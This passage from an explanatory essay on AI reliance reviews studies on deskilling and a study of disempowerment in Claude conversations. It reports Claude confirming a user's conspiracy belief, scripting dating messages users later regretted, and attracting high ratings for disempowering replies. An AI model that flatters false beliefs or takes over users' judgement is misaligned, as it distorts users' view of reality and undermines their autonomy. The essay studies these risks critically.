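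Losing an aid can even improve performance. When Italy banned ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. The novices probably improved because ChatGPT had been giving them bad code, or code they could not use properly. An advisor that was always right would not have held them back like this, so the result does not apply to the earring.

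There is less evidence on whether people recover skills they have actually lost. Margondai and colleagues accept the long-standing finding that people relearn things much faster than they first learned them, and expect this to hold for skills that have faded through reliance on AI. But they worry about how long relearning takes. A doctor who would regain her ability to spot adenomas after a month of practice may still miss some during that month.

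The Norwegian trial is compatible with recovery, since the experienced doctors' last phase came about four months after the one with AI. But the researchers did not show that these doctors had got worse in between, so they may have had nothing to recover from. A proper test would measure the same people's unaided performance before they started using the aid, during the period when they relied on it, immediately after they gave it up, and again some months later. None of these studies took all four measurements.

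In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that nobody can currently tell whether AI is eroding skill across the population. AI companies' records show what people ask for and what they get, but not whether they could have done it themselves. Experiments can test that, but only on small groups in particular settings. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests of what they can do unaided, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

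### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

A person can keep all her skills and still let an advisor lead her away from what she cares about. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.) In their terms, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

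On this definition, a person can lose a skill without being disempowered. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. A person can also defer to somebody without being disempowered. If the earring sends a wearer to the job she would most value, and she knows what she is doing, she would not count as disempowered, even if she could never have found the job herself. The definition is close to what Enoch calls non-alienation and leaves out what he calls sovereignty. But Sharma and colleagues do say that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, however good its intentions.

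The researchers could not observe people's values directly, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One of Anthropic's models rated each conversation that passed an initial filter. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that she was the target of a conspiracy. It appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of users handing over their moral judgements or their decisions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

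Some users resembled the earring's wearers. Some of them asked Claude for the exact words to send to someone they were dating, sent them, and came back for the next message. Claude sometimes told them how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked what to do before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. These people may still have been able to decide for themselves. The researchers looked at single conversations rather than following people over time, so they could not tell whether using Claude made people dependent or whether people turned to it because they were already struggling. Many of the most dependent users had little other support, and about a quarter had none they could rely on.

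Signs of actual harm also appeared, but rarely. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Typically, they had sent a message it drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In another 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs and in some cases acted on them. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may not go back and tell the chatbot.

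Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, since those signs often included regret. But ratings were still above average when users had come to believe something false. Most of these users went on believing it, so as far as they knew, Claude had helped them.

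This is a practical reason to distrust the earring's record of wearers without regrets. People can be pleased with advice because it was good or because they have not noticed what was wrong with it, and their approval looks the same in both cases. An advisor that is always right would never deceive anyone about a conspiracy, but its wearers' satisfaction would not prove that it was always right.

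Sharma and colleagues also raise the possibility that the high ratings reflect a robust human desire to defer. That would fit the experiments in which people preferred doctors who said what they would do. The ratings can't show whether this explanation is right, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them what they thought.
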